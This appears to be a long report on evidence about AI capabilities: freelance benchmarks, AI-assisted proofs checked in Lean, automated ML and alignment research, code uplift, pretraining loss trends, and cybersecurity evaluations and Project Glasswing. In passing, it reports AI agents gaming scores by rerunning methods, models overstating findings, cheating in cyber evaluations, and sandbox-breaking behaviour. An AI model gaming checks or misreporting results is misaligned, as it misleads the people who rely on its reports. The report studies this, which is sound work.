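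Task length, the most obvious explanation, is unlikely to account for most of the gap of 70 percentage points if longer projects are no harder for AI within the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks take people about seven hours on average, and the freelance projects take about 29. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, is also evidence against this explanation, because its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30%.

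Supplied context doesn't explain the gap either, because both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI all the information it needs and little else. Clutter may help explain the low scores on APEX-Agents, which hides the relevant files among half-finished documents from other projects. But APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, so the effect of the clutter alone is unknown.

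The scope of the work matters more. A GDPval task is typically one piece of a job, such as an email, a spreadsheet or a report. A freelance project may require several files that agree with one another. In one common failure, a house's appearance changed from one picture to the next. If errors were independent, an AI system that gets each file right 80% of the time would get all the files in a set of five right only 33% of the time.

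The most important difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is probably the file types. GDPval tasks mostly require text and Microsoft Office files, which AI handles well, while Remote Labor Index projects require video, audio, 3D models and technical drawings. The Remote Labor Index test computers also run Linux, which doesn't support industry-standard programs such as Photoshop, so the AI has to use weaker substitutes. At the benchmark's launch, the projects AI completed successfully were often written reports or code for interactive charts. But AI also succeeded at some audio editing and image generation, so it doesn't fail at everything other than text. Projects in 3D design or animation require the AI to look at or listen to its own work and fix any mistakes.

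Despite their different scores, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use similar grading methods, in which human experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. But GDPval's experts say which version they prefer, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators must also decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. A report can be better than a mediocre human one and still need corrections before anyone can send it out. GDPval may also be slightly too easy in places, because about 5% of its tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed, and an AI asked for a forecast may find the outcome on the web.

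Partial credit also raises scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and research planning. The best two models met an average of 65% of the marking criteria. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 17.9% of the freelance projects. A manager who receives a research plan that meets two thirds of the criteria still has to find and fix the rest. Hong reported in November that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

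### What a perfect score would leave out

Even an AI system that completed all 240 projects might not be able to replace a freelancer. The benchmark leaves out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

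The briefs are also unusually good. The freelancer who had finished each project supplied its brief, and the team checked that it contained enough information to do the work. A real client may ask for "something modern", reject the first draft and only then explain what the company's other products look like. Every project in the benchmark is a single exchange, so the AI never has to ask a question, notice that the client wants the wrong thing, or respond to feedback. Feedback could also help the AI, because a client who pointed out the rounded prongs might have received better ones an hour later.

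Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with near-perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing files and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. The benchmarks also isolate each task from a company's policies and strategy. Freelancers rarely know much about these, so the omission matters less for the Remote Labor Index than for GDPval, which covers occupations where workers usually have an employer.

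### Records from the freelance market

A client can benefit from unreliable AI by trying it first and hiring a person if the result is poor. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600. With a 15.8% chance of success, trying AI first would save an average of about $95 in freelance fees, less than the $150 that Fable 5 was allowed to spend. With a 41.3% chance, it would save about $248. The AI often costs less than the $150 limit, but the client also has to spend time checking its work. Early successes were also worth less than the average project, as the six that Manus completed had cost their clients $1,720 in total, or about $287 each.

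Demand for some freelance work fell long before AI could complete many projects. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes an academic study of 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, listings for work that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% compared with listings for manual-intensive work. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* describes a study by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and New York University of 92,547 freelance writers on Upwork. In the first few months after the launch, the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%, with the largest declines among the most experienced writers.

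These declines began almost three years before the best AI system reached an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. That rate doesn't count several ways AI can reduce demand for freelancers without completing a whole project alone. For example, a client may write a short text with ChatGPT instead of hiring anyone, or a freelancer using AI may finish in three hours what used to take five. But AI may not have caused the whole decline, because other economic changes during the same period may have affected some kinds of work more than others.

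Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. Freelancers' profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful. The university's own magazine, UCLA Anderson Review, attributes this to AI narrowing the gap between skilled and less experienced workers, so clients can treat them as more interchangeable.

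That explanation is plausible, but AI could also have made the profiles less informative. If every freelancer uses a chatbot to write a polished profile, clients learn less from reading one, even if they care about skill as much as before. The data also end in March 2026, when the best AI system completed about 4% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, so they can't show how clients respond to a system that completes 41%.

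OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that clients now request AI for a wider range of work and combine tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects have bigger budgets and take more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns fees from freelance contracts. Their findings are compatible with the UCLA study, because AI-related projects can grow while demand for other work falls. But larger budgets don't prove that AI made the work more valuable. Businesses that ask for AI may have had bigger projects to begin with.

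## Research in mathematics and machine learning

AI's mathematics scores closely match its real achievements in the field. The main reason is probably that a computer can check a proof completely, whereas people still have to judge whether a client would accept a freelance project. AI's record in machine learning research, the work of building better AI systems, is much more mixed.

Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level questions with definite answers. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology site QbitAI, the best AI score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last question that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

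A benchmark question is easier than an open problem in one respect, because its author already knows that someone can find an answer. But two months after the tier was saturated, AI helped settle perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had worked out with Claude. The work took months of expert guidance, according to a guide to the first reactions (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Alpöge published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead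 released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results.

The people who work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof within about a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. The first was whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer can flawlessly prove the wrong statement. The formal statement passed because Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

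Independent checkers matter because the checking software can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. A false proof would have to get past all of the checkers, including one that Breitner wrote, which has a formal proof of correctness.

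Mathematicians had no such check for a human proof of the same hypothesis, released the same day. Torres reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft for months. About eight hours after the draft went online, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Reliable checking also lets an unreliable system produce reliable results. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one of every 1,000 attempts on average. In 3,000 independent attempts, it would find at least one about 95% of the time, and checking the attempts in Lean would identify it. A reviewer who accepted only 1% of the faulty proofs would, on average, approve about 30 of them along with the three valid ones.

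The computer check covers only what the code states. OpenAI also used AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", meaning that speeds grow without limit in a finite time. Torres cites a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof published with this result did not match the written one. A reader of the written proof therefore can't rely on the computer check of the Lean proof.

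These results are strong evidence of leverage within mathematics, but they differ in how much AI did alone. Torres contrasts Alpöge's months of work on the Riemann proof, which shows what an expert can achieve with AI, with 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those came from a single prompt, and many show autonomous performance. Mathematicians may also need years to turn the proof's 17 million lines into ideas they can use, so it could take much longer to affect the rest of the field than it took to produce.

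### Two unpublished papers

Machine learning researchers have no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a new idea is interesting or an experiment supports its conclusion. They usually rely on conference reviewers, who often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The results suggest that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

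Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, rented processors for experiments and access to the web.

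The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge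 leap".

More time or money probably would not have fixed the papers, since both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. The reviewers' success does not show that they can check papers as reliably as Lean checks proofs, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

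Two rejections are too few to show much about how often agents would succeed. The collaborators' median prediction was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and if that were right for each paper, both would fail about half the time (0.7²). The grades and logs are better evidence, because neither paper came close and the same mistakes recurred. GPT-5.6 Sol also made most of these mistakes when it tried the second question in OpenAI's own scaffold, but it had the opposite problem with its budget, spending its $3,000 in just over two days.

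The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These factors could have lowered the grades somewhat, but they don't explain why the agents ignored the page limit or abandoned their plans so early.

### A method the models had to invent

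Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent an AI training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

This result complicates the idea that AI succeeds whenever a computer can measure success. A computer can measure the gain from a training method, yet both models fell far short. An agent can use that measurement to judge its last idea, but not to work out what to try next, and when each trial takes a lot of resources, it can't try thousands of ideas and keep the best. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so thinking of the idea was only part of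 the difficulty.

Fable 5's 2% may be a poor measure of its ability. Kirgis and colleagues left the model out of their own study because Anthropic had limited what it can do in advanced AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch AI's test, the score partly measures the safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% is more informative, although it comes from a single research problem.

### 28 researchers and 150 attempts

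Agents did far better when each attempt took little time and compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering the user, in small AI models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and posted the result for the others to build on.

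The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score across three to five benchmarks. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't score well by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

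For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher would earn for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

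The contest favoured the agents. Each researcher submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs all day. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and some of those scores were lucky. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about two points, the best would score about five points above the average. Chen and colleagues accept both objections and don't treat the result as a direct comparison between AI and human researchers.

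On all ten problems, the agents' top method did improve the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks compare the methods with no treatment, so they don't show whether the agents would beat researchers who could also run experiments.

The agents mostly refined known techniques. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach from earlier research. This kind of search suits a problem where a half-hour experiment gives a fairly trustworthy answer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and they did this poorly.

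Agents sometimes cheat even when the score is fairly trustworthy. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Errors could be much harder to notice for questions with no good benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could look compelling while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI detect. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly for that reason.

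One experiment in the study comes close to AI developing its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its work, so the 65% may overstate how well the training worked, though it needed only about 2,400 examples.

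### What eight times more code implies

Companies' own records could show whether AI is speeding up research as a whole. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note on METR's website, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026) tries to estimate how much more research that represents.

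Kwa starts from a standard economic model in which research output is code^β × other work^(1−β). Kwa sets β, the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The earlier formula for speeding up part of a job would allow at most a doubling, but it assumes that people keep the same mix of work. Under that assumption code could also no more than double, so an eightfold rise means the mix has changed. Kwa's model can allow for this by varying how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other work, such as planning and interpreting results:

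| How easily code replaces other work | Implied coding speed-up | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would leave them far more time for everything else. If extra code is very useful, a smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold rise.

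The model is much more sensitive to the value of the code. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which on Kwa's assumptions lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also write more lines for the same purpose. By a very rough estimate, developers in METR's early-2025 trial added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this as well lowers the gain to about 2 times. People also build things they would never have written by hand, and may spend more time coding than is useful because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, counting only AI's help with code.

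Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who also worked on the developer trial, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the amount of useful code has risen only about 2.5 times. Kwa's basic formula would then give a gain of about 1.6 times.

Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters. Kwa argues that wordiness can't explain most of this rise, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and Kwa thinks the newer models are not much wordier. This argument doesn't address Rush's point about low-value code, which could have multiplied as coding became easier. Anthropic could help settle the matter by having staff rate the usefulness of a sample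 of old and new code changes.

### From researchers' output to AI progress

Even a true doubling of researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace equals researchers' output^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power held fixed, Kwa's 2.5 times becomes about 1.7 times, and the 1.6 times implied by Rush's figures becomes about 1.3. The same eightfold rise in code could therefore mean that AI progress is 30% or 70% faster, depending mainly on how valuable the code is.

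Both figures are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Under this formula, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the pace of progress. Kwa finds the gap worrying because a company that waits for that doubling before taking special precautions could automate nearly all of its coding first.

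Staff surveys don't narrow the range much. METR urges caution about self-estimates such as the roughly fourfold productivity gain reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In another survey in the card, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffold. Asking about particular tasks might give clearer answers. Epoch AI has split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, which could show whether progress is spreading beyond code.

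Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in the pace of AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

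A steady rise in the index is evidence against a large acceleration, but AI may still have contributed. If each advance takes more effort than the last, a company needs more and more research to keep its pace. AI may be supplying some of that research, and the rise might have slowed without it.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, soon gave AI more credit. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The newest models may have begun to help more in the weeks between the two statements. But his remark is an executive's judgement, so it deserves less weight than the October finding, which rests on an index and a record of code changes, until the company publishes newer figures.

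### A sudden improvement in prediction

OpenAI's record shows the clearest change of pace. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51.

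In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use loss in shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the following nine months than in the previous three years.

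The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog's author doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

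If the break is real, AI need not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could have solved the problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it could not exploit before. The slow period makes the later fall in loss look steeper. Anthropic's loss, which had kept falling before 2026, shows a less distinct acceleration, according to Techkoll.

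A faster fall in loss does not necessarily mean that finished models improve faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own shows a break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, and that OpenAI's gains came from different mixtures of lower loss and better use of reasoning at different times.

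The capability indexes also have earlier breaks in trend, whose causes are similarly hard to establish. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

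These explanations should become easier to tell apart over time. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the old ideas and spare computing power run out. If AI's own research is the main cause, the fall should continue or steepen as the models improve, even when computing power grows no faster than before.

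## Cybersecurity tests and what AI has done to real systems

As in mathematics, a computer can often check the result of a cybersecurity test, for example by whether the model reached a protected file, so scoring needs little human judgement. The tests differ mainly in how closely the target resembles a system that people use and defend. The simplest are short puzzles, while more realistic tests use known flaws in real software, simulated networks, or current software that the model must search for flaws without being told where to look.

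### Puzzles and known flaws

In a "capture the flag" puzzle, the player breaks into a small practice system to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

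The puzzles soon became too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers six tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, the leading models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. OpenAI has retired its own puzzles because they are saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

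Puzzle scores can also obscure differences between models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, so they look about equal. But Epoch AI used newer and harder benchmarks and found Mythos Preview much better at developing exploits, or working methods of attacking a system through a flaw.

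ExploitBench tests that skill on 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component. The model gets a description of each flaw and the fix that removed it, and has to build an exploit for the unfixed version. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest effort setting. But a model earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts fully succeeds, so the score measures what it can do with several tries. Astra also benefited from remembering old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

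To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory may have inflated Astra's perfect score on the original test, but Astra can also exploit flaws that were not in its training data.

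Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and a model can improve at the first while still lagging at the second. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an Anthropic benchmark of 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and missed about 190, while Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% and missed about 342. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but was still well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

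Tests on known flaws can resemble real attacks, because many organisations take weeks or months to install a security update. During that time, an attacker can study both the flaw and its fix, much as a model does in ExploitBench.

### Networks that nobody is guarding

A real intrusion usually takes many steps across several machines. AISI tests AI systems on this kind of attack using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses that experts arranged into a chain. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

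In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If each step were independent and equally hard, the failure rate per step would have fallen from about 3.7% to 1.6%. If the two versions were equally capable, ten attempts each would still produce a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

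These networks lack the security staff and defensive software that a well-run company uses to detect and stop intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

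Results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggest that the lack of defences in some tests matters. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, gave Astra 22 short challenges of three kinds. Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 85%, and at simulated network attacks, where Sol had averaged 94%. At evasion, or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The set is small, but evasion was the only skill that hardly improved, and a model doesn't need it on an unguarded network.

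Other features of the tests may have lowered or raised the scores. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. But AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may have inflated some scores.

### Software that people use

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. The model gets only a goal that Irregular can verify, so the model may have to discover a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

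| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people's predictions were a poor guide to what would be difficult for AI. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place. For example, Astra took over part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

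OpenAI obtained a stronger result when its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised Astra without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

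The two results may differ because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents at its highest effort setting, while Irregular's tests had no internet access. The two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI ran several such evaluations and described two successes, so Astra's success rate is unknown.

OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra "Critical", the level in its safety framework for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Two successes described in detail are weak evidence that Astra can do this to many systems, although OpenAI also relied on other tests. The company had some reason not to exaggerate, because it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

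Tests on an organisation's own systems come closest to real use. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) cites a US official who said the model had found weaknesses during an authorised exercise. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the UK's science ministry and its National Cyber Security Centre accept that artificial test environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

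### More flaws than people can fix

AISI could repair what it found because it owned the platform, but fixing flaws in other people's software takes much longer. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

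By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of those flaws had confirmed fixes, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project:

| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
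| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

VulnCheck's percentages imply a total of about 26,000 findings. Fewer than 1% had a confirmed fix, and about 90% had not reached a maintainer. The number of fixes had roughly doubled since May, but the backlog had also grown because so many new reports had arrived.

The ledger does not show how many of the findings were right. Of the 449 reports with a final status, 45% ended in a fix and 55% in withdrawal. Some of the withdrawn reports were probably false alarms, but a maintainer can dismiss a mistaken report much faster than fix a real flaw, so early results will overstate the share of withdrawals. The ledger may also omit repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own software.

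After a flaw is found, people do most of the slow work of getting it fixed. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw exists, judge how dangerous it is, tell the maintainer privately and agree on a repair that doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install the update. AI can help with some of these steps. OpenAI, for example, had Astra write reports and propose repairs for the flaws it found. But METR's study of coding patches found that maintainers often reject AI-written patches that pass the tests. Anthropic thinks progress in software security now depends on how quickly people can verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how quickly anyone can find them.

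In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier finds it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw protects people who use the software, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's count of flaws. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He could be right even if Epoch AI is correct that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting them.

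Mozilla, which has the staff to keep up with bug reports, has worked with Anthropic all year to find and fix flaws in Firefox using successive Claude models. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Pogorelec, says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery, so although the earlier rounds made Firefox safer, they left many bugs for a better model to find.

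### A puzzle that took half an hour

Some answers are so easy to check that a single correct one settles the question. Many digital signature systems depend on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" numbers behind several curves in a standard adopted in 2000, but did not explain where the numbers came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to give itself a secret way in. An NSA employee remembered that they had come from a joke phrase, and other people searched for it.

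In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found, in under half an hour, how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

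Anyone can check the answer by running the generator from the right starting point and comparing its output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, which allows about 10^48 possible values. Even with a trillion guesses, a wrong theory would have less than one chance in 10^36 of producing a particular seed. Wrong ideas therefore did little harm, and nobody had to trust the model's reasoning, as with proofs checked in Lean.

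The discovery makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, though the NSA could in principle have tried many starting times and kept a convenient result. A finding about an old number is useful as soon as someone confirms it, but finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a fix.

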